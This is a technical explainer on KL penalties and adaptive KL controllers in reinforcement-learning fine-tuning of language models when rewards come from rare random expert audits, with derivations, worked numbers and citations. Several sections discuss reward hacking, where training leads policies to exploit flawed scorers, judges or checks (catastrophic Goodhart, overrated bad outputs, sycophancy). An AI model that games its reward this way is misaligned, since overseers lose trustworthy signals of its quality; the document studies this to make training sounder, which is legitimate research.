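# KL penalties and adaptive KL controllers when rewards come from rare audits

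## Audited rewards and the penalty for leaving the reference model

After a language model's initial training on text, developers often adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Scoring each output must take few resources because training uses so many. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sampled two million outputs for a training run. Scorers that use few resources, such as a second model that predicts human preferences or a program that runs a few tests on generated code, make mistakes. Training can then lead the model to produce more outputs that exploit those mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

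An expert would make fewer mistakes but cannot read two million outputs. As a compromise, the expert audits a small random share of them, and the trainer scales up those scores so that the reward is right on average. The rest of the procedure is unchanged and usually includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is the model at the start of training. This penalty applies to every output, including those the expert never reads. On average, the reward and the penalty balance where the trainer intended, but a real training run takes a finite number of noisy steps, and many of those steps may include no expert scores.

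### One training step

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y. The model being trained is called the policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the policy as a probability distribution over whole outputs, which is sufficient until individual tokens matter.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, use a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One step has four parts:

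1. The policy writes several outputs for each of several prompts. One of their experiments uses 16 prompts with 16 outputs each, so 256 outputs per step.
2. The scoring procedure assigns each output a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts from each reward the average reward of the outputs to the same prompt. The difference is the output's advantage: how much better it did than a baseline expectation.
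4. For each output the algorithm computes the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change of the parameters would make that output more probable. It multiplies each gradient by the output's advantage, adds up the results, and moves the parameters a short way along the sum.

The parameters move along g = Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), where Aᵢ is the advantage of output i. Suppose four outputs to one prompt earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the step makes the first two outputs more probable and the last two less probable. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect for that prompt.

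Algorithms differ in how they compute the baseline. Many implementations also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Li and colleagues show that this division can spoil the averaging that scaled-up audit rewards depend on.

### The reference policy, the KL divergence and β

The reference policy is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from the start of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

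KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and the reference policy might give each a probability of 0.5. If training raises the policy's probability of "yes" to 0.9, the log-ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for "yes" and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for "no". Weighted by the policy's probability of each answer, these average to 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 ≈ 0.37 nats. The log-ratio of a single output can be negative, as it is for "no" here, but the average is always zero or more.

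KL divergence is asymmetric. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the KL term penalizes the policy for putting probability where the reference would not. If the reference gave "yes" a probability of only 0.01 and the policy gave it 0.5, the divergence would be about 1.6 nats.

The training objective combines the two quantities:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL coefficient β sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given drift from the reference model. In the two-answer example, let "yes" earn a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0, and set β to 0.5. The untrained policy scores 0.50. A policy that answers "yes" 90% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.72. A policy that always answers "yes" scores only 0.65, because going from 90% to 100% increases the penalty more than the reward. The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over β, which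 here answers "yes" about 88% of the time.

A language model generates an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The log-probability of the output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio splits into one term per token, and trainers can apply the penalty token by token. They estimate it from the tokens the policy sampled, using one of several formulas that differ in noise and in the gradients they yield. If a 500-token output has an average log-ratio of 0.01 nats per token, its total is 5 nats, and at β = 0.005 the penalty subtracts 0.025 from the reward.

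### Why trainers penalize drift

Ziegler and colleagues, who trained a version of GPT-2 on human comparisons of texts, gave three purposes for the penalty. One is to act as a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's outputs, so a policy that keeps its variety incurs a smaller penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that when reward is the only objective, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or spreads it over the top outputs if several tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

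The penalty also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. A reward model learns from a limited set of texts, often outputs of the reference policy, and its scores become less trustworthy for texts unlike those. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this effect in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small policies against imperfect reward models and measured quality with two stronger ones. With β at 0.001, quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak by the end of training. With β at 0.01 or 0.05, it fell by at most 0.007. These drops are small and come from single runs, so they illustrate the mechanism but give only a rough idea of its size.

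Lastly, Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, and asked people to judge only the style.

If the expert is reliable, audited training has much less need of a KL penalty to keep the policy within the reward model's range, because an expert score remains valid however far the policy drifts. Variety and coherence still need protection, especially if the expert grades a narrow property such as factual accuracy. The penalty also cannot replace the audits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a method that uses only the policy and the cheap scorer's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer wrongly accepted outputs while preserving the correct ones. Two worlds can produce identical training records but differ in which accepted outputs are right. This limit applies to the KL penalty because, like other forms of regularization,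 it uses only those records.

The KL penalty is less common than it was. Lambert describes current practice as a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning and tool use, no KL term. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, sometimes let a controller adjust β during training. In one recipe for terminal agents that Lambert worked on, a small KL term made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0. He attributes the wider trend to automatic checks being much harder to exploit than reward models. That may be true of good checks, but on a task that Moya and colleagues built with an exploitable check, ordinary training reached 99.4% acceptance and 2.2% correctness.

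### The audited reward estimate

Moya and colleagues define an audit as revealing whether an output is correct, but an audit can also give a graded score. Let p be the known probability that an output goes to an expert, and let r be the score the expert gives it, or would give it if asked. The audited reward estimate is r/p if the output is audited and zero otherwise.

If the reward is r/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, its average is p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r, the true score, for any p. Its mean square is p × (r/p)² = r²/p, and subtracting the squared mean gives the variance, r²(1 − p)/p. Halving the audit rate therefore roughly doubles the variance when p is small. Dividing by the audit probability is an idea from survey sampling, which *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces to a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson.

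With r = 1 and p = 0.01, one output in a hundred scores 100 and the rest score 0. The average is 1, as it should be, and the standard deviation is about 10. A batch of 64 outputs contains no audit with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. Other batch sizes and audit rates give these shares of batches without an audit:

| Outputs per batch | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.8% | 53% | 94% |
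| 256 | under 0.001% | 7.6% | 77% |
| 512 | under 0.001% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 1,024 | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 36% |

Larger batches help. Li and colleagues train on 256 outputs per step, Wang and colleagues on 512, and Ziegler and colleagues on 512 or 1,024. But experts are expensive, which pushes p down. At p = 1%, a run as long as Wang and colleagues', with 600 steps of 512 outputs, would require about 3,000 expert judgments. If a trainer can afford only 300, most batches will again contain none.

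Batches that do contain an audit are distorted too. Suppose eight outputs to one prompt all deserve a score of 1, and the expert audits one of them. The audited output receives 100 and the others receive 0, so the group average is 12.5 and the advantages are +87.5 for the audited output and −12.5 for each of the other seven. The update makes seven good outputs less probable because the expert did not audit them. Over many steps these errors cancel in the average gradient, but each step can be badly wrong.

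Wang and colleagues observed something similar in training. Their audits replaced an easy-to-compute reward with a better one and added a fine for inflated scores. They raised the fine as audits became rarer so that audit probability times fine stayed constant. The most negative advantage was −28.7 when they audited 2% of outputs, −7.5 at 20%, and −1.3 with no audits. Judge models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 71.4% of the time with 20% audits, 67.2% with 2% audits, and 66.6% without audits. They attribute part of the difference to the noise, since a few fined outputs dominated each update. Frequent audits also bring in more of the better reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, although a control with 5% audits and no fines gained only 1.4 points over no audits.

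### Audits as corrections to a cheap score

Giving every unaudited output zero reward discards the information a proxy score could provide. In a common variant, every output receives a proxy score f and an audit adds a scaled correction, so the reward is f without an audit and f + (r − f)/p with one. The average is again r. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) analyzes this estimator for statistical surveys. Random auditing adds a variance of (r − f)²(1 − p)/p for a given output, and setting f to zero recovers the earlier formula. The trainer must fix the proxy score before the draw that decides on the audit, a condition that *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) spells out. The trainer may use earlier audits to fit the proxy, but not the current one.

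A good proxy greatly reduces the noise. If f = 0.9, r = 1 and p = 0.01, the variance falls from 99 to about 1. But the noise returns in full when the proxy is badly wrong. An output with f = 1 and r = 0 receives +1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the other 1%, and reward hacking consists of such outputs. The noise was milder for Li and colleagues, who audited 28% of the outputs that passed a weak check in an arithmetic puzzle. An undetected hack kept its reward of 1.2, and a detected one received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 ≈ −5.94.

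Even that amount of noise seems to have reduced accuracy. Two correction schemes that were unbiased in this sense were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than a biased but less noisy scheme with the same audit budget. Auditing every passing output, which the unbiased schemes imitate on average, came within about two points of the less noisy scheme. Li and colleagues conclude that the randomness of the estimates and the way the schemes allocated audits caused the drop in accuracy. The puzzle runs had no KL term, so the KL penalty cannot explain the drop.

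Unlike the audited reward, the KL penalty applies to every output. In the earlier pure audit scheme with r = 1 and p = 0.01, an output that has drifted by 5 nats at β = 0.005 receives a penalty of 0.025. Its reward is 100 if the expert reads it, four thousand times the penalty, and zero otherwise. Averaged over many outputs, the reward is still larger than the penalty, at 1 compared with 0.025. But in a batch without an audit, every reward is zero, and so is every advantage that comes from reward. With 64 outputs per batch, more than half of all batches contain no audit, and in those updates only the penalty changes the policy.

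## Why audit noise leaves the intended optimum unchanged

Even if most updates contain only the penalty, training does not, on average, settle closer to the reference model than the trainer intended, because the rare audited rewards are large enough to compensate exactly. The proof is short, but it depends on conditions that common training code violates.

### The objective is linear in the reward

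Written out for a single prompt, the training objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward appears only in the first term of J, which is a probability-weighted sum of the scores. Let R be the audited reward estimate, whose average over the audit draws is r(y) for each output y. Replacing r with R and averaging over those draws therefore gives the same J. This holds for every policy, so the policy that maximizes J is also unchanged.

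The audit probability p does not affect the expected gradient either. Training estimates the reward's part of the gradient from terms of the form R ∇ log π(y), which average to Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y). The audit probability can even differ between outputs, provided that it is never zero and the trainer divides each audited reward by that output's audit probability.

### The policy that maximizes the objective

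Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, finds the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier. A rewriting that Korbak and colleagues use is quicker. Define a target policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β [log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. When this replaces r(y) in J, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

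J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Any other policy's objective is lower by β times its divergence from π*. In the earlier yes-or-no example with β = 0.5, a policy that always answers "yes" has a divergence of 0.127 nats from π*, so its objective is 0.064 below the optimum.

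Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes only Z. As Zhao notes, a very large β keeps the optimum near the reference policy, and a very small one concentrates it on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference policy can produce. A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly. Its optimum is then the representable policy with the smallest divergence from π*. Audit noise doesn't change which policy that is, because it leaves J unchanged for every policy.

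### Averaging before exponentiating

The reward must be averaged over audits before taking the exponential. For an output with r = 1, β = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the optimum multiplies the reference probability by exp(1/0.1) = exp(10), about 22,000, before normalization. Using the reward from a single sample instead would give exp(100/0.1) = exp(1000), a number with 435 digits, if the output was audited (r/p = 100), and exp(0) = 1 if it was not.

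Averaging many of these factors doesn't remove the error, because the huge one dominates. The average factor is about 0.01 × exp(1000), which corresponds to a reward of 99.5 when the true score is 1. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies this quantity, β log E[exp(R/β)], when a reward model's scores are uncertain. The quantity is never below the average reward, and for small uncertainty it exceeds the average by about the variance divided by 2β. The paper also derives a cautious version, −β log E[exp(−R/β)], which is never above the average. For the audited reward, the cautious version is about 0.001, so a trainer who treated audit noise as uncertainty about the output's quality would erase almost all of the reward.

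A method that samples outputs from the reference model and weights each by exp(reward/β) would have this problem. Policy-gradient training avoids it by multiplying each gradient by the reward itself. The effects of many audits add up in the policy's log-probabilities, and the exponential applies only to the total.

### The balance with two actions

Suppose the policy chooses between two actions, with reward r for the first and zero for the second. Let π be the probability of the first action and θ = log(π/(1 − π)) its log-odds, and let θ_ref be the log-odds under the reference policy. The derivative of J with respect to π is r − β(θ − θ_ref), because the derivative of the KL divergence is the difference between the two log-odds. Changing θ by a small amount changes π by π(1 − π) times as much, so

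dJ/dθ = π(1 − π) [r − β(θ − θ_ref)]

Inside the brackets, the reward is constant and the pull toward the reference grows in proportion to the displacement. They balance at θ = θ_ref + r/β, which is the closed-form optimum written in log-odds. For the yes-or-no example, where r = 1 and β = 0.5, the numbers are:

| Displacement θ − θ_ref | Probability of the first action | Reward | Pull toward the reference | Gradient |
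|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 | +0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.5 | +0.098 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 1.5 | −0.023 |

Now suppose a single draw at each step sets the reward to 100 (with probability 1%) or zero. At a displacement of 2, the bracket is 100 − 1 = 99 in one step out of a hundred and 0 − 1 = −1 in the other 99. The average is 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, so the balance point does not change. But the policy never settles there, because it makes many small moves toward the reference for each large move away. The learning rate and the audit rate determine how far it strays from the balance point.

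### What the argument needs

The result depends on four conditions, and each has a common device that breaks it:

1. β is fixed, or at least independent of the audit noise. An adaptive KL controller breaks this, because a large audited reward moves the policy and the controller then changes β in response.
2. Each update is linear in the reward. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation breaks this, as do clipping rewards, capping the size of the gradient, and optimizers such as Adam that rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients.
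3. Steps are small enough for the policy to average over many audits before it moves far. A high learning rate breaks this, and a run that ends after a handful of audits never gets the chance to average.
4. The gradient of the KL penalty is correct. Code that differentiates a sampled KL estimate often breaks this: Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that one common estimate then gives a gradient of zero on average and another penalizes the reversed divergence, which has a different optimum.

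Clipping violates the second condition and can change the optimum substantially. If the trainer clips audited rewards at 10 to keep updates stable, the average reward in the two-action example falls from 1 to 0.1. The displacement at balance then falls from 2 to 0.2, and the policy picks the better action 55% of the time instead of 88%.

Subtracting the average reward of a group of n outputs is a milder case. The subtraction is linear, but the average includes the output's own reward, which multiplies the expected reward gradient by 1 − 1/n. If the penalty is a separate loss term, its gradient doesn't shrink, so with eight outputs per prompt the balance would move from 2 to 1.75. Subtracting the average reward of the other seven outputs instead removes the discrepancy.

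The third condition concerns what happens after an unbiased but very noisy step. In the two-action example, starting from the reference policy with a learning rate of 1, one audited reward of 100 would move θ by 0.25 × 100 = 25. There, π(1 − π) is about 10⁻¹¹, so the penalty can hardly move the policy back. A learning rate of 0.001 would move θ by only 0.025. Steps that avoid this problem still leave some error. When Tang and Munos trained small tabular policies with correct KL gradients, the policies approached π* but leveled off before reaching it, and the remaining gap shrank as the number of samples per update grew.

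### Errors that a policy can seek out

A reward that is usually zero and occasionally 100 looks like a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, one whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the training reward as true utility plus an error. It proves that if the rewards of the reference policy's outputs are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward level and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches that level within the budget. When the error is heavy-tailed and utility is light-tailed, such a policy can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than the reference policy.

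The construction moves a little probability onto outputs with extreme rewards. Suppose a reference output scores above t with probability exp(−√t), a heavy tail. Raising the probability of scores above one million to 1 in 100,000 adds about 10 to the average reward but only 0.01 nats to the KL divergence. If the probability were exp(−t), a light tail, the same change would add about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case Z is infinite, so the closed-form optimum doesn't exist.

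Their version for language models has three conditions. Each action must lead to a fixed next state, which holds because generating a token just appends it to the text. The reward must depend only on the finished text. And the *average* reward of each text, taken over any randomness in the scoring, must have a heavy-tailed distribution across the reference policy's outputs. (No finite set of texts has a heavy tail in the strict sense, so they apply the result to rewards that a heavy-tailed distribution fits well over a large enough range.)

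Audit noise doesn't contribute to the last condition. Averaged over the audit draw, each output's reward equals the expert's score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have an expected audited reward above 1, whatever the audit rate. A policy can't learn to produce texts that are more likely to be audited, because each draw is new and doesn't depend on the text. It can learn to produce texts that a reward model overrates, because the model will overrate the same text again.

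The argument that audit noise leaves the optimum unchanged relies on audit errors averaging to zero for each output separately. Errors that average to zero only across outputs of the same quality are also sometimes called unbiased, but they can leave some outputs overrated. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β raises expected utility without limit when utility and error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit. They then give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, yet selecting for ever higher reward stops improving utility because the errors cancel only across different outputs.

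An error tied to particular outputs can do damage even without a heavy tail. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model in which an automated judge overrates a few rare bad outputs. Suppose the reference policy produces bad outputs 0.1% of the time. Their true score is −1, but the judge gives them +1. Good outputs get 0 from both the judge and the expert. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy against the judge produces bad outputs about 96% of the time. The optimal policy against audited expert scores with p = 0.01 produces them about once in 22 million outputs, even though the audit noise on a bad output has a standard deviation of about 10 and the judge's error is only 2.

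That comparison is between optima, and a trainer still has to find the bad outputs. At the start of training, only about 1 in 100,000 audited outputs would be bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues collect expert labels before training and use them to correct the judge. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, labels on the starting model's ordinary outputs left the reward hacking in place, while labels chosen to cover outputs that training might come to favor reduced it. Audits during training have an advantage over labels collected beforehand because they sample the current policy, so they find bad outputs more often as these become common.

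It is unclear how often catastrophic Goodhart occurs in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, and their search for adversarial texts found none that earned a large reward while adding little KL divergence. They also note that the low-KL policies in their theorem are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training might not find them. They are more worried about capping KL divergence or adjusting β to hold it at a target, because a policy that already hacks its reward occasionally can then gain more by making each hack more extreme, without increasing KL. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports a similar dependence on tails. Normally distributed errors do little harm, but errors with a thicker power-law tail than the goal itself make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among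 top-scoring cases.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) accept the negative result but replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large probability ratios. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy tails that includes exp(−√t). In the numerical example above, the shift with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats has a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 977 nats. They too observe that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they created the heavy tails in their experiments by altering the rewards or attacking the reward model.

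In audited training, the practical risk is that part of the audit error comes to depend on the output. If the trainer divides audited scores by 0.01 but the selection software actually sends 3% of long outputs to the expert, every long output earns three times its true score on average. The policy can then learn to write long outputs, and more audits at the same skewed rates would only make it learn this more reliably. More audits wouldn't remove the expert's mistakes either, because the audited reward averages to the score the expert gives, including any preference for a particular style.

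## What the penalty does to the policy between audits

At the intended balance in the two-action example, 99 updates out of 100 move the policy back toward the reference. With small batches, these updates can often undo most of an individual correction from the expert before the next audit, but the policy's average displacement from the reference stays where the trainer intended.

### A linear model of the displacement

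Let x be the displacement θ − θ_ref, the policy's log-odds minus the reference policy's. Suppose each update changes x by

c(R̂ − βx)

where c is the learning rate and R̂ is the average of the audited reward estimates in the batch. The numbers below are calculations from this simplified model, not results from a training run.

The ordinary gradient in the two-action case has an extra factor of π(1 − π). Natural-gradient methods remove it by dividing by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameter affects the output probabilities. When the parameter is the log-odds, the Fisher information is also π(1 − π), so dividing by it leaves only c(R̂ − βx).

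The same form holds for more than two actions. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that, before normalization, each natural-gradient step multiplies every log-probability by 1 − cβ and adds c times the action's reward. The paper's penalty on low entropy is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. With exact rewards, the distance to the optimal log-probabilities shrinks at least as fast as (1 − cβ)ⁿ over n steps, up to a constant factor.

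The linear model omits the noise from sampling actions. A real policy learns about the first action's reward only when it takes that action, and the natural gradient divides the reward by the action's probability to compensate. If the policy takes the action 88% of the time, this raises the variance of a single audited estimate from 99 to about 113. If it takes the action 1% of the time, the variance is about 10,000. The calculations below are therefore reasonable for common actions but underestimate the noise for rare ones.

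### How fast a correction decays, and what remains on average

The update can also be written as

new x = (1 − cβ) × old x + cR̂

If a batch contains no audit, R̂ is zero and the update multiplies the displacement by 1 − cβ. After n such updates, a fraction (1 − cβ)ⁿ of an audit's effect remains. When n is the gap until the next audit, this is the retained fraction.

In the long run, the average displacement m is the same before and after an update. Since the average of R̂ is r, this requires m = (1 − cβ)m + cr, which gives m = r/β. So m does not depend on the learning rate, the audit rate or the batch size.

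They do affect the spread around that average. The audit draws in each batch are independent of the current displacement, so the long-run variance v satisfies v = (1 − cβ)²v + c² Var(R̂). Solving for v gives

v = c Var(R̂) / [β(2 − cβ)]

which is roughly c Var(R̂)/(2β) when cβ is small. For a batch of B outputs with the same true score, Var(R̂) = r²(1 − p)/(pB).

A batch contains pB audits on average, so the average spacing between audits is 1/(pB) updates. Over a gap of that length, the retained fraction is about exp(−cβ/(pB)). The standard deviation of the displacement, divided by its mean, is about the square root of cβ/(2pB). Both depend on one ratio:

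cβ/(pB)

Each update, the penalty removes a share cβ of the policy's displacement, so a correction lasts for roughly 1/(cβ) updates. The average number of audits in that time is the inverse of the ratio. If this number is large, the policy averages over many audits, and neither forgetting nor fluctuation matters much. If it is below one, the policy mostly reflects the latest audit or the lack of a recent one.

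The variance formula agrees with *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017), which shows that training with a constant learning rate first approaches an optimum and then keeps moving around it. The variance of this movement is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size and the curvature of the objective (β in the linear model). Their derivation assumes small steps and roughly Gaussian noise. The noise from a single audit is far from Gaussian, but the mean and variance above require only independent draws with finite variance.

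The thesis *Distributed stochastic optimization for deep learning* (2016) gives the exact variance for the same kind of one-dimensional model and notes that larger batches reduce the variance but don't bring the average to the optimum in fewer updates. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports simulations in which the variance falls in inverse proportion to the batch size. The simulated process was designed to have this property, so the result checks the formula but provides little evidence about real training.

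### The sawtooth

With r = 1, β = 0.5, c = 0.04, p = 0.01 and one output per update, an audit gives a reward of 100 and moves the log-odds by 0.04 × 100 = 4. Each later update removes 2% of the remaining displacement, so about 13% of the correction is left after 100 updates.

Suppose for simplicity that an audit arrives exactly every 100 updates. The displacement then jumps to 4.61 at each audit and decays to 0.62 before the next. If the reference policy gives both actions equal probability, the probability of the better action falls from 99% to 65% between audits.

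The average displacement over the cycle is exactly 2, the intended value. One audit contributes 4 to the displacement at first, 3.92 after one more update, 3.84 after two, and so on. These contributions add up to 4/0.02 = 200. With one audit per 100 updates, the average is 200/100 = 2. This sum already includes the decay, so the decay can't lower the average further.

When audits arrive at random, as real ones do, the standard deviation of the displacement is 2, the same as its mean. The policy is below the intended displacement about 60% of the time, and occasional clusters of audits push it far above. If a trainer stops at an arbitrary update, there is about a 30% chance that the displacement is under 0.5 and the better action's probability is under 62%. A trainer who keeps only the final model therefore can't rely much on an average over the whole run.

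When the gaps between audits are random, half of them last fewer than 70 updates. On average, about a third of the correction remains at the end of a gap, compared with 13% for a gap of exactly 100 updates. But 13% of gaps last more than 200 updates, and by then less than 2% of the correction remains.

Larger batches change the picture. With 64 outputs per update, one audit contributes only 100/64 ≈ 1.56 to the batch average and moves the log-odds by about 0.06. Audits arrive every 1.6 updates on average, so 97% of each small correction remains when the next one comes. The displacement stays near 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table shows this and a few other settings, all with r = 1, β = 0.5 and an average displacement of 2:

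| Outputs per update (B) | Audit rate (p) | Learning rate (c) | cβ/(pB) | Average spacing of audits, in updates | Retained over that spacing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.04 | 2 | 100 | 13% | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 78% | 0.71 |
| 64 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.031 | 1.6 | 97% | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 15.6 | 73% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.004 | 0.2 | 100 | 82% | 0.63 |

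Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves the ratio unchanged, so it does not improve stability. It also matters which outputs count toward B. A batch of 64 might contain eight outputs for each of eight prompts. If learning on one prompt has no effect on the others, only the eight outputs for the same prompt can sustain a correction, and the second row applies. In a language model, corrections usually carry over to some extent, so the relevant B is probably between 8 and 64.

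Lowering the learning rate c reduces the fluctuations but slows the approach to the balance. Starting from the reference policy, the average displacement after n updates is (r/β)[1 − (1 − cβ)ⁿ]. With c = 0.04, a run of 600 updates almost reaches the intended average of 2. With c = 0.004, the same run reaches about 1.4. A short run can therefore end closer to the reference than intended because training was too slow, and this is easy to mistake for the penalty undoing what the policy learned from the audits.

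At the other extreme, Cen and colleagues show that setting c to 1/β reaches the optimum in one step when rewards are exact. With single audited rewards, the same setting would make the displacement 200 after each audit and zero after each update without one, though the average would still be 2. Their analysis also covers inexact rewards and gives an error floor proportional to the largest error. That floor isn't much use for audits, where the largest error is 99 even though the average error is zero.

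The leveling-off that Tang and Munos saw in tabular policies fits this account of noise. But their rewards did not come from intermittent audits, so their experiment does not measure how fast a language model forgets a correction.

### Why performance can fall when the average is right

The average displacement can be correct even when the average probability is wrong, because probability is a curved function of the log-odds. At positive log-odds the curve is concave, so a drop below the average lowers the probability more than an equal rise increases it.

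Suppose the displacement is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, and the reference policy again gives both actions equal probability. The average displacement is 2, but the average probability of the better action is (50% + 98%)/2, or about 74%. A policy that stayed at 2 would choose it 88% of the time. In the example with one output per update, the average probability is about 84% with evenly spaced audits and 77% with random ones. With 64 outputs per update, the loss from the varying displacement is about a quarter of a percentage point.

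The effect reverses for rare actions because the curve is convex at negative log-odds. If the reference policy's log-odds are −6, a steady displacement of 2 gives the better action a probability of 1.8%, while alternating between 0 and 4 gives an average of about 6%. Alternating increases the reward, but at the chosen β the KL penalty rises by more. The objective is lower in both examples because a steady displacement of 2 is its only maximum.

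With ordinary gradients, the factor π(1 − π) multiplies both the reward and the pull. Near the balance it acts like a smaller learning rate, but it also changes with the displacement. The long-run average of π(1 − π)(r − βx) must be zero, so r/β is a *weighted* average of the displacement, with more weight on moments when the policy is uncertain.

If the better action is already likely, steps become smaller as its probability rises. The policy then spends more time at high displacements, and its ordinary average displacement ends up above r/β. If that action is rare under the reference, steps are smallest near the reference. The average then ends up below r/β, so the penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference than intended, even though each gradient estimate is unbiased. Small steps and large batches reduce both deviations.

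Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the slow steps in a more general setting. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward across the policy's likely outputs, which is r²π(1 − π) in the two-action example. They prove that training must take a long time to raise the expected reward when this variance is low, because the lower bound on the time grows as one over the cube root of the variance. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the link between reward variance and training speed.

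Audit noise does not help with this problem. It makes the score of the same output vary from one audit draw to the next, but it does not increase the difference between the average scores of different outputs. An audited reward can therefore have a variance of 99 while the expected gradient is almost zero. An expert who wants to correct a behavior that appears in one in a thousand outputs faces both a noisy reward and a tiny expected gradient.

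### When the average itself moves

The penalty does cause a lasting bias if something shrinks the audited rewards but not the pull. Suppose that the average audited reward is sr instead of r, with s between 0 and 1. The forces then balance at sr = βx, so the average displacement is

s × r/β

This is the optimum of the unaltered objective with a coefficient of β/s, which we call the effective coefficient. In the earlier example, clipping audited rewards at 10 corresponds to s = 0.1, which raises the effective coefficient from 0.5 to 5.

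Gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers such as Adam can change the balance between the audit reward and the KL penalty, because they shrink rare large updates more than frequent small ones. Shrinking both terms by the same factor would only lower the learning rate. When the shrinkage is unequal, a lower learning rate or a longer run does not restore the balance.

*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) explains that clipping affects only the initial speed of convergence when gradients are exact, but introduces a bias that the trainer can't avoid when they are noisy. The average of many clipped gradients can differ from the clipped average gradient in both size and direction.

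*Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) analyzes a quadratic objective with a fixed limit λ on the size of each gradient. With one output per update, the same calculation for the linear model puts the balance at

pλ / [(1 − p)β]

as long as clipping affects the audited updates and no others. For λ = 10 this is about 0.2, close to the result of clipping the audited reward itself. The expert's score does not appear in the formula. A score of 1 becomes an audited reward of 100 and a score of 0.5 becomes 50, but both exceed the limit and have the same effect on the policy. The paper also proves that the average of the parameters over the run converges to the shifted point. Averaging checkpoints would smooth the sawtooth but leave this bias in place.

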